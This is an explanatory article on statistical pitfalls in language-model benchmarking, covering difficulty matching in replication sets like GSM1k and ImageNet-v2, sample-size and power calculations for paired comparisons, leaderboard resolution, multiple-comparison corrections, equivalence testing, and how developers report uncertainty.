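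Fourteen people are too few to support that. If the two sets of results are independent, the difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of 0.39 and a 95% interval from −0.5 to +1.1. People could be solving anywhere from 12% fewer to 27% more problems on GSM1k. If the same 14 people took both tests, the interval would probably be narrower, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their two scores it would still run from −0.3 to +0.9. A difference in difficulty large enough to lower a model's accuracy by three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

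The second check had more data, but it tested whether the new problems looked like the old ones, which they could do even if they differed in difficulty. Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% expected from guessing (p = 0.11). If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the new problem, at most about 5% of the new problems were recognisable at sight.

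For the third check, the researchers used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found minimal differences. But the largest version of GPT-2 solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, or about 12 and 8 questions. With so few successes, its true success rate on GSM8K could be half or three times its rate on GSM1k.

Comparing the models with each other gives better evidence than any of these checks. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL scored 82.6% on GSM8K and 7.2 points lower on GSM1k. Nine other models scored between 78% and 82% on GSM8K and fell by an average of 1.0 point. Harder questions would presumably have lowered all ten scores, so about 6 points of the fall need another explanation. That is more than the 3.2-point margin for one model at this accuracy. With the second prompt, the model's score fell by 7.4 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this model's training,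 which rewarded individual reasoning steps, passed on information about GSM8K's solutions.

In the GSM1k study, models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.03). This is consistent with partial memorisation, although there are clear exceptions.

### ImageNet-v2: a large drop after careful matching

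ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories and was for years the main test of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs, ImageNet-v2. They collected candidates from about the same period as the originals on the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid online workers to confirm the labels.

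Every model did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 photographs, the 95% margin of error on a score is at most 1 point, so chance in the choice of photographs could not explain the drops.

Recht and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.11 points on the new one, so better models tended to lose less. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test set, recent models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate photographs.

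Yet ImageNet-v2 had been matched to ImageNet on difficulty, as measured by selection frequency, the share of workers who confirm that a photograph shows the object on its label. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish photographs had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of the ten new goldfish photographs had one in that range too. The average selection frequency was 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-v2, so the new set looked, if anything, a little easier.

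### Coins that land heads ten times

The averages were misleading because each selection frequency came from only about ten workers. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and coins in pile B are fair. To match B to A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that land heads every time, which is about one in 1,024. The chosen coins have the same record as those in pile A, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails. Only new flips can reveal this, because the coins were chosen for their old ones.

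The same effect occurs with votes on photographs, but it is smaller. In the researchers' simple model, the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, and ImageNet's follow Beta(α + 1, β), which is shifted upwards. With α = β = 2, the averages are 50% and 60%. If eight of ten workers confirm a photograph, Bayes' rule gives an expected true frequency of 71% for a Flickr candidate and 73% for an ImageNet photograph. Both estimates are below the observed 80% because luck probably raised each photograph's vote, and each moves towards the average of its own collection. A Flickr candidate matched to an ImageNet photograph with the same vote is therefore slightly harder on average.

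Over all possible vote counts, with n workers per photograph, the true frequencies in the "matched" set follow

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)\;+\;\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta).$$

The first part is the intended ImageNet distribution, and the second is the distribution of the unfiltered pool. With ten workers, the pool's share is 4/14, so 29% of the set is distributed as if the matching had no effect on it.

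| Votes per photograph (n) | Share of the matched set that still follows the pool |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 40 | 9% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% |

Collecting more photographs does not change these shares, because they depend only on n. A larger test set makes the wrong answer more precise.

### How much of the drop remained

Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes for every photograph in ImageNet-v2 and for a sample from ImageNet. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, whereas ImageNet-v2's average had earlier appeared to be two points higher than ImageNet's.

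Both averages are well above the original ones, so the workers or the task had changed. This time the researchers paid more, accepted only workers with a good record and showed a different mix of photographs. They argue that this should affect both sets equally, since workers could not tell which set a photograph came from. They also went back to the original votes and repeated the matching with five votes per photograph, setting the rest aside. The matched set averaged 71% on the votes used for matching and 69% on the others, while ImageNet stayed at 71%. The bias was therefore present in the original data too, although this check cannot establish its full size.

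They also varied the pool by removing candidates that fewer than two of four set-aside workers had confirmed, and then matched again. If matching worked perfectly, this would not change the result. The new matched set had nearly the same average selection frequency, but accuracy on it was about three points higher.

They estimated how much of the accuracy gap came from the failed match by reweighting ImageNet-v2 so that its selection frequencies, measured with the new votes, had the same distribution as ImageNet's.

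| Adjustment | Average gap between the two sets |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting with 5 new votes per photograph | 8.5 points |
| Reweighting with 10 | 7.3 points |
| Reweighting with 40 | 5.7 points |
| Reweighting with 40, then a jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| Statistical model of the votes | 3.6 points |

Reweighting on noisy votes has the same bias as matching on them, so the gap keeps shrinking as votes are added. The jackknife leaves out one vote at a time, measures how the estimate changes and uses the change to estimate the result for unlimited votes. The last method treats each vote count as a random draw based on a hidden true frequency. It estimates the distribution of those frequencies and how accuracy depends on them, then calculates accuracy for ImageNet's distribution.

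The final estimate is 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, so less than half of the drop, and probably about a third, remains unexplained. The remainder could come from other differences between the photographs or from models fitted to the old test set. Engstrom and colleagues can't tell how much each contributes. They suspect that part of the remainder is more of the same bias, because their statistical model ignores that some workers approve nearly everything and others are strict.

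The correction also weakens the original study's argument that better models lose less accuracy on new photographs. The slope of new accuracy against old accuracy was 1.13 in that study's data and is 1.01 ± 0.09 after the correction, so the pattern is no longer clear. A slope near 1 still means that progress on ImageNet carried over almost in full to new photographs.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include all four from the ImageNet-v2 paper, trained five people to label photographs in all 1,000 categories. These people were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-v2, while every model did worse on ImageNet-v2. This does not invalidate the statistical correction, since online workers did confirm the new photographs less often. But whatever made those photographs harder for models did not make them harder for trained people,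 and a developer might reasonably want a model to handle them too. With only five people, the result is better evidence against an 11-point drop in human accuracy than against a drop of one or two points.

### What makes a question hard for a language model?

GSM1k matches problems on the number of steps and the size of the answer, which people can read off a written solution. These may not be what makes a problem hard for a model. To test this, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimates difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of several benchmarks.

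They used item response theory, which test designers developed for school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates both together from the table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version,

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty, b, has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. Unlike a simple success rate, b accounts for which models attempted the question, so a question does not look easy just because only strong models tried it.

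Kordi and colleagues compared these difficulties with features that people use to judge questions.

| Feature | Benchmark | Rank correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Length of the answer | MATH | 0.56 |
| Length of the answer | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The two highest correlations in the study are 0.49 and 0.56, and most are close to zero. On GSM8K, the number of steps accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the difficulty ranking (0.49² = 0.24). GSM1k could therefore match GSM8K exactly in the number of steps and still be harder or easier for models.

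The correlation of −0.08 for MATH probably makes human labels look worse than they are. The study used 1,324 MATH problems, exactly the number of level-5 problems in the test set, so it seems to cover only the hardest level. Correlations are weaker within a narrow range of difficulty. In the MATH-500 example, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65% at level 1 to 10% at level 5. Human labels can separate very easy problems from very hard ones, but they are too coarse to guarantee that two tests match in difficulty to within a few points of accuracy.

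### Difficulty from a handful of models

Difficulty estimated from only a few models has the same weakness as selection frequency, because each model's answer is like one worker's vote. For a question that 60% of all models would answer correctly, the success rate among 12 models has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Under the assumptions of the coin-and-votes formula, matching on 12 answers would leave 25% of the set following the original pool, and matching on four runs of a single model would leave 50%. If the 12 models were closely related, their answers would provide even less information.

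Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated the difficulty of 41,871 questions from the answers of 12 models. Their version of item response theory also estimates how sharply each question separates strong from weak models, how often a weak model guesses it, and how often even the best model can get it right. It therefore estimates four numbers per question from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. To test stability, they repeated the estimation on random subsets of the questions, and the new difficulties correlated with the old ones at 0.74 to 0.95. This check varies the questions but keeps the same 12 models, so it reuses the same answers to each question. Only a different set of models would provide new ones.

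Using the very models under comparison adds a further problem. Imagine six models, each with an 80% chance of answering every question in a test. All the questions are equally hard, but by luck all six models will answer about 26% of them correctly. Suppose the test's makers remove these as too easy. The six models' average score on the rest is

$$\frac{0.80-0.80^6}{1-0.80^6}=73\%.$$

The scores have fallen seven points, although the remaining questions are no harder than before. A seventh model of the same ability that was not used to select the questions would score 80% and appear clearly the best.

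*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) presents a benchmark on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. Li and Huang tested six models on 3,000 questions, then used the results to cut the list to 2,492. All six models had answered 477 of the 508 removed questions correctly. Removing the questions lowered the models' scores by 3.9 to 5.9 points, even though no model was retested.

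Some of that fall reflects real differences in difficulty. If the models' successes had been independent, all six would have been right on about 600 questions, but all six were right on 1,595, so many questions were easy for every model. Measuring how much of the fall was luck would require new answers to the retained questions.

Removing easy questions also makes gaps in accuracy look larger. Kimi-K3 led MiniMax-M3 by 10.4 points on the full list and by 12.4 on the shorter one, although its lead in number of questions fell slightly, from 313 to 308. The percentage rose only because the total was smaller. McNemar's test avoids this problem because it ignores questions that both models answer correctly. By this test, the difference was significant for 11 of the 15 model pairs on both lists.

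Li and Huang published the full list as the reference for comparisons and warn that the usual intervals have no demonstrated coverage on the shorter list. They also state that difficulty estimated from six models is not a stable property of a question. A new model's entry in their table should be its score on all 3,000 questions.

### Better ways to match

The most direct remedy is to measure difficulty again after matching. The new votes or answers must cover both sets and must not be used to choose the questions. If the averages then differ, the analyst can see that the matching failed and estimate by how much. Ruling out small differences this way can take many people. For GSM1k's timed test, an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference in the number of problems solved would take about 400 people per test, if each person took only one. With the 14 people who took part, only a difference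 of more than 25% had that chance of being detected.

When models are used to estimate difficulty, they should not be among the models being compared. Kordi and colleagues did something similar when they tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used for their estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of questions to the hardest, so the estimates held for these new models. The two groups should come from different developers where possible, because difficulty estimates from closely related models may partly reflect weaknesses that they share with the models being compared.

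An analyst who cannot collect new data can still correct for the noise. One method is to move each observed value towards the average of its own pool before matching. In the earlier example, eight votes out of ten would count as 71% for a Flickr candidate and 73% for an ImageNet photograph. The two matched sets then have the same expected average if the assumed distributions are about right. The jackknife needs fewer assumptions, but it removes only part of the bias when there are few votes. The analyst can also check for noise by repeating the match with half of the votes. If the accuracy gap grows, as it did from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues went from ten votes to five, noise is affecting the result.

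The developers of a new benchmark can avoid matching altogether. They can write twice as many questions as they need, divide them at random and keep one half secret for several years. The halves differ in difficulty only by chance, which the ordinary standard error covers. A drop in accuracy on the secret half that is too large to be chance would be strong evidence of leaked questions or of tuning to the public half. Recht and colleagues would have preferred to test ImageNet this way, but they knew of no secret half.

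## Which gaps a leaderboard can resolve

Leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score, have the same kind of limit as GSM1k's timed test. They can reliably separate two models only if the true gap between them is large enough for the number of questions. Kotawala (2026) calculated this limit for two public leaderboards in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. On the first, 11 of 40 gaps between models were too small for the number of questions. On the second, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were also too small, even though the benchmark has 12,032 questions.

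### How many questions a gap needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power in a test at the 5% level. If the true gap between two models is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance at that level, the observed gap falls below the threshold about half the time, so the power is only about 50%. To reach 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

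For a paired comparison, let d be the share of discordant questions and let δ be the true gap. The standard error of the gap is the square root of (d − δ²)/n. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

If two models disagree on 20% of the questions and the true gap is 10 points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.19/0.01, or about 150 questions. For an independent comparison, such as one model's accuracy in two categories, p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) replaces d − δ², and the result is the number of questions needed in each category.

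| True gap | Paired, 10% discordant | Paired, 20% discordant | Paired, 30% discordant | Independent, near 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 | 390 in each |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 | 1,570 in each |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,900 | 5,900 | 9,800 in each |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. The formula can also be solved for the smallest gap that a given benchmark can detect with 80% power. For the 30 AIME problems, this is about 25 percentage points if the models disagree on 30% of them, although the normal approximation is rough with so few questions.

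Miller gives a version for repeated runs:

$$n=\frac{7.85}{\delta^2}\left(V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{pred},A}+V_{\text{pred},B}}{K}\right).$$

V_data is the data variance of the gap, and K is the number of runs per model. In his example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures reflect his earlier mistake about how much pairing reduces the data variance. With the correct value, 1/12 instead of 1/9, the detectable gap falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The same mistake affects his advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, because he bases it on a calculation that detecting a 3-point gap without prediction noise takes 969 questions. With the correct variance, it takes 727.

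### Two leaderboards

For each pair of models, Kotawala used the observed accuracy gap and the share of discordant questions to calculate how many questions would be needed for 80% power, then divided the benchmark's actual size by that number. A pair counts as "resolved" if this resolution ratio is at least 1.

The first data set, from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, covers five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which makes ten pairs of models per benchmark. None of the seven gaps of 2 points or less were resolved. Six of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points were resolved, as were all 23 gaps above 5 points.

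The second covers the top ten models on MMLU-Pro from version 2 of the leaderboard. These are six of the nine neighbouring pairs:

| Ranks compared | Gap | Discordant questions | p-value | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 6.6 points | 24% | below 0.001 | 433 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.7 points | 3% | below 0.001 | 778 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.9 points | 26% | below 0.001 | 5,787 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.9 points | 12% | 0.007 | 13,086 |
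| 3 and 4 | 0.1 points | 0.4% | 0.10 | 34,092 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.1 points | 24% | 0.85 | 2.7 million |

Resolving the gap between ranks 5 and 6 takes seven times as many questions as resolving the gap between ranks 2 and 3, though the two gaps are almost the same size. The models ranked second and third, which seem from their names to be closely related, gave different results on only 3% of the questions, so there was little noise in the difference between their scores.

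A gap must be larger to count as resolved than to count as statistically significant. The ratio reaches 1 only when the observed gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 or less. The gap between ranks 8 and 9 has p = 0.007, so it is unresolved, although most researchers would call it significant. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio adds no information to the p-value. The ratio also depends on the observed gap, which varies by chance. If the benchmark has exactly an 80% chance of detecting the true gap, the observed gap will be smaller than the true gap about half the time, and the pair will then count as unresolved.

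The ratio therefore can't show whether a benchmark is large enough. To find that out, the analyst should put the smallest gap that would matter into the formula in place of the observed gap. Kotawala checked this use of the formula on three pairs from the first leaderboard with gaps of 6 to 10 points, repeatedly drawing the number of questions the formula gave and running McNemar's test on each sample. The test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples, compared with the intended 80%. With a fifth fewer questions, it detected the gap in about 70%.

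Questions on one subject may also tend to favour the same model. When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six. Resolving the 6.6-point gap between ranks 4 and 5 then required 13,621 questions instead of 433, because much of the gap came from particular subjects. This correction is appropriate for claims about subjects outside the benchmark. For new questions on the same 14 subjects, four is the better count, because those subjects are fixed, not randomly sampled. The corrected count is also uncertain with so few clusters, and in a bootstrap of the subjects it was five about as often as six.

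### A factor of two in the calculator

Kotawala also warns of a mistake that doubles the number of questions a benchmark appears to need. An analyst with only a calculator for independent comparisons might allow for pairing by multiplying its answer by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two models' question scores. For two models at 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the independent formula gives 1,468 questions per model. Multiplying by 0.70 gives the correct figure of 1,028.

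According to Kotawala, however, three common tools (a formula from the statistician Jacob Cohen's textbook, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr) return 736 questions per model for this example, so the analyst would end up with 515. The Python library statsmodels returns 1,471, which leads to the right answer.

The mistake is possible, but this account of the tools is doubtful. An answer of 736 would be correct for comparing one model with a fixed, known score, but it is half the number needed for the independent comparison the tools are meant for. The two-proportion function in R's pwr package uses the two-sample formula, which gives 1,471 here, the same as statsmodels. An analyst can avoid the problem by checking the calculator's answer against the independent formula before multiplying. Kotawala does not claim that any published evaluation has made this mistake.

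The study also describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, although Miller derives it for paired comparisons. The study finds that McNemar's test needs a median of 2.15 times fewer questions across the 40 pairs. This reduction therefore measures the effect of pairing, not an improvement on Miller's method.

### A rule of thumb for the paired error

The formula needs the share of discordant questions, which leaderboards rarely publish. Wang's rule of thumb for single runs, that a paired gap is about as uncertain as one model's score, gets around this. In terms of variance, the rule is

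$$\operatorname{Var}(a-b)\approx p(1-p).$$

For two models of similar accuracy, this rule amounts to a correlation of 0.5 between their question scores. Wang explains it by assuming that each question has its own chance of success, u, which is the same for both models and drawn from a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. Most values of u are then near 0 or 1, and each model's prediction variance, u(1 − u), averages p(1 − p)/2. Because the models share u, the data noise cancels when their scores are subtracted, leaving only their prediction variances, which add up to p(1 − p).

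The rule can be tested on 20 pairs using the counts of discordant questions in two 2026 studies. Kotawala lists nine pairs for MMLU-Pro and seven close pairs from the older leaderboard. The other four come from a study of Bangla medical texts by Ali and colleagues, described below. The actual standard error was within 10% of the rule's prediction in ten pairs and more than 10% smaller in the other ten. In one pair it was only a seventh of the prediction. It was never more than 7% larger than predicted.

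The rule therefore seems to be a safe default, at least for models with similar scores. It fails mostly for closely related models, such as the pairs on MMLU-Pro with correlations of 0.75 to 0.99. Two nearly identical models can agree on almost every question if they answer without much randomness, whereas Wang assumes that models draw their answers separately. For such pairs the rule can hide a real difference. Its standard error would give the gap between ranks 8 and 9 on MMLU-Pro a p-value of 0.05 instead of 0.007. Wang notes an exception in the other direction for multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing, where the noise is closer to that of an independent comparison.

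The next table extends Wang's significance thresholds for HumanEval's 164 problems to 80% power. The last column gives the true gap that each design would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.80 times its standard error.

| Comparison of two models near 50% accuracy | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | True gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, one run | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
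| Independent, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points | 3 to 6 points |

Even if a developer's change really improves accuracy by 8 points, a paired comparison with one run has only about a 50% chance of producing a significant result.

### Testing many pairs at once

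If an analyst makes 20 comparisons between equally accurate models, testing each at the 5% level, one will give a false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The number of comparisons grows quickly as models and prompts are added. In Arawjo's example, eight models tested with five prompts each give 40 combinations, and therefore 780 pairwise comparisons.

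The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, m. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect. Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and never detects less:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, down to 1 for the largest.
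3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.
4. Call a result significant if its adjusted value is 0.05 or less.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method, from 1995, allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the significant results. The analyst compares the i-th smallest of the m p-values with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest i whose p-value is at or below that threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. This suits a search through many pairs for differences to study further. If the analyst finds 40 significant gaps, about two may be false.

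The Romano-Wolf method uses the correlation between comparisons made on the same questions. The analyst resamples the questions, keeping all the models' answers to each question together, and shifts the results so that every true gap is zero. The largest gap in each resample, measured in standard errors, shows how large a gap chance alone can produce somewhere in the table. If the largest observed gap passes the resulting threshold, the analyst sets it aside and repeats the test on the remaining pairs, for which the threshold is lower. When many comparisons are strongly correlated, these thresholds can be much lower than Holm's. Arawjo's simulations favoured this method only with 30 or more questions, because it is unstable on smaller samples.

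Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026) give a small example of Holm's method in *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*. They asked 19 models to choose the right medical specialty, out of five, for each of 546 symptom descriptions written in Bangla. They then compared four pairs of models with McNemar's test.

| Pair | Only first correct | Only second correct | p-value | Multiplier | Holm-adjusted p |
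|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM and Bi-LSTM | 51 | 22 | 0.0010 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Gemini and Grok | 17 | 6 | 0.0347 | 3 | 0.104 |
| XLM-RoBERTa and Grok | 28 | 39 | 0.2218 | 2 | 0.444 |
| SVM and XLM-RoBERTa | 31 | 38 | 0.4701 | 1 | 0.470 |

Gemini's 2.0-point lead over Grok is significant on its own but not after correction for four tests. The bootstrap interval for the lead, 0.4 to 3.9 points, excludes zero because Ali and colleagues corrected the p-value but not the interval. A corrected interval needs a confidence level of 98.75% instead of 95%, since 5% divided by four is 1.25%. It runs from about −0.2 to +4.2 points, which includes zero. The lead would also not be significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, because its p-value is the second-smallest of the four and exceeds the threshold of 0.025 for that rank.

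Even a correction for four tests may be too lenient here. Gemini and Grok had the highest and lowest scores of the five large language models in the study, so theirs was the largest of ten possible gaps. If all five models were equally accurate, chance would produce a largest gap of at least 2.7 standard errors about 5% of the time, and this gap is only 2.3. An analyst should correct for all the comparisons they could have reported, not only those they did. A single comparison planned before seeing any results needs no correction.

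For the leaderboards, Kotawala builds the correction into the number of questions needed. Correcting for 40 comparisons roughly doubles that number and raises the unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. On MMLU-Pro, four pairs remain unresolved after a correction for the nine neighbouring pairs. Kotawala says that the same four also remain unresolved after a correction for all 45 pairs, which multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.14. But the larger correction adds a fifth unresolved pair, since ranks 5 and 6 would need about 12,400 questions and the benchmark has 12,032. The top ten looks better separated by the usual standard of significance, with six of the nine gaps significant after Holm's correction for nine tests.

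### Why significant gaps are often too large

A comparison with low power often misses real differences and exaggerates the ones it finds. On 30 questions with one run per model, a lead must be at least 17 percentage points to be significant under the mid-p version of McNemar's test. If one model is truly 5 points better, any significant lead it shows will be at least three times its true advantage.

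This effect is weaker on larger samples. The normal approximation gives the following results when the true gap is 5 points and the models disagree on 20% of the questions.

| Questions | Power | Average size of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 15 points |
| 100 | 20% | 11 points |
| 300 | 50% | 7 points |
| 620 | 80% | 5.6 points |

Across all comparisons, the observed accuracy gaps between models are correct on average. The gaps that pass a significance test are exaggerated on average, because on a small benchmark a gap passes only when chance has made it unusually large. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the threshold, which makes the exaggeration worse. With 50 questions, about one significant result in 40 favours the weaker model.

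A developer who plans a follow-up test from an exaggerated lead will make it too small. Suppose a model has a statistically significant lead of 11 points on 100 questions, but its true lead is 5. Using 11 points in the sample-size formula gives about 120 questions, and a test of that size has only about a 23% chance of detecting the true lead. If the follow-up finds no significant lead, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model got worse or that the first result was luck. It is safer to plan for the smallest lead that would matter, or for the lower end of the first test's interval if that is well above zero.

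### Showing that two models are about equal

The equivalence test that Halsey recommends for this purpose consists of two tests. One checks whether the data rule out a lead for model A as large as the chosen margin, and the other does the same for model B. Both must be significant at the 5% level to show equivalence.

Two models count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the gap between them, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely within the equivalence margin. The chance of falsely claiming equivalence is 5%, not 10%, because the true gap can lie beyond only one end of the margin.

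*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) tested six models on 268 questions that require both research and calculation. It calls Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick a "statistical tie" because none of the three pairwise differences was significant. Readers can work out the number of discordant questions for each pair from the published error counts and p-values.

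| Pair | Discordant questions | Gap | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Gemini | 22 to 14 | 3.0 points | −0.7 to 6.7 |
| Opus and Llama | 25 to 15 | 3.7 points | −0.1 to 7.6 |
| Gemini and Llama | 19 to 17 | 0.7 points | −2.9 to 4.4 |

With a margin of 5 points, only Gemini and Llama are equivalent. Opus could be more than 6 points better than either of them, which would be a large advantage when it solves only 20% of the questions. Even a 5-point margin is wide at that accuracy.

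Two of the earlier comparisons also look different when tested this way. Ali and colleagues call the SVM, a much older kind of model that is cheaper to run, "statistically indistinguishable" from XLM-RoBERTa. The 90% interval for the SVM's lead runs from −3.8 to +1.2 points, which shows that the two are equivalent within 5 points. The p-value of 0.47 could not show this by itself. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between ranks 8 and 9 has a 90% interval from 0.3 to 1.4 points. The difference is significant, but the two models are equivalent for anyone who doesn't mind a gap of 2 points.

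Showing equivalence takes at least as many questions as finding a difference. If two models have exactly the same accuracy and disagree on 20% of the questions, it takes about 690 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 points of each other. If one is truly 2 points better, it takes about 1,400, because the true gap is then closer to the 5-point limit. On 30 questions, the 90% interval for two such models would extend about 13 points either side of the observed gap, so the test could never show equivalence within 5 points.

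## How published results report their uncertainty

To check whether two models differ in accuracy, a reader needs to know how many questions they answered, how many times each model ran and how often the two disagreed. Developers usually publish some of this. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the testing report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, shows what is typically available and missing.

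### What developers publish

The card's summary table has 17 rows of scores for four models, with the best score in each row in bold. Most of the Opus 5 scores are averages over five runs, and competitors' scores come from their own documents or from public leaderboards. The table has no error bars, but later sections give the number of tasks in most benchmarks, so a reader can roughly estimate the uncertainty.

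On DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks, Opus 5 scored 68.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired comparison of single runs would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. Running each model five times would reduce this to 1.9 points if all the data noise cancelled, but it would stay close to 4.3 if most of the noise came from the choice of tasks. The 3.9-point gap therefore has a p-value between 0.04 and 0.36. Readers could work out where in that range it falls if they had both models' results on each task.

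Some of the gaps are very small. On ArXivMath, which has 49 research-level problems, Opus 5 averaged 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them over four runs, a difference of one correct answer out of 196 (178 versus 179). GPT-5.6 Sol's 86.7% corresponds to 170 correct answers, but it comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and Anthropic notes that an older Claude model scored higher in the company's own testing than on that leaderboard.

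Several charts in the same card do have 95% intervals. For ProgramBench, in which models rebuild 166 programs, Anthropic says it calculated the interval from the variation in scores across tasks. For three tests of visual skills, the captions give only "95% CI" and the number of runs, five, so it is unclear whether the interval covers the choice of questions. Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour has bootstrap intervals from about 3,200 investigations per model, two from each of 1,600 starting instructions. Each pair is a cluster, so if Anthropic resampled investigations individually instead of in pairs, the intervals could be up to 29% too narrow.

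In 2024, Anthropic advised researchers to report a standard error with every score. For comparisons between models, it also advised reporting the difference in scores, the standard error and confidence interval of that difference, and the correlation between the models' scores. Anthropic's summary table for Opus 5 includes none of these figures.

Later releases are similar. The main table in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, gives standard errors for only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on it and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Even if both standard errors were 4.5 points and the scores were independent, the gap would be 3.7 standard errors, so it is clearly real. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 65.0% to 63.6%, but the table gives no standard errors to help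 readers judge whether that 1.4-point gap is due to chance.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, points out that the chart comparing two models on this task has the caption "a single run per model". Each attempt used about 1,000 agents, so repeating it would be expensive, but readers can at least tell from the caption that the variation between runs is unknown.

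Arawjo surveyed how other organisations report uncertainty in a blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. The table combines that survey with Anthropic's documents.

| Publisher and result | Error bars | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 summary table | None | |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 on ProgramBench | Yes | 95% interval, from variation across tasks |
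| Anthropic, Opus 5 on visual tests | Yes | 95% interval, source of variation not stated |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 release table | One benchmark | Standard error |
| Google DeepMind, mathematics system | Yes | Standard error |
| Epoch AI, interactive charts | Yes | Standard error, labelled in only two views |
| Scale AI, leaderboard | Yes | A "range", not explained |
| METR, length of tasks that models can complete | Yes | 95% interval |

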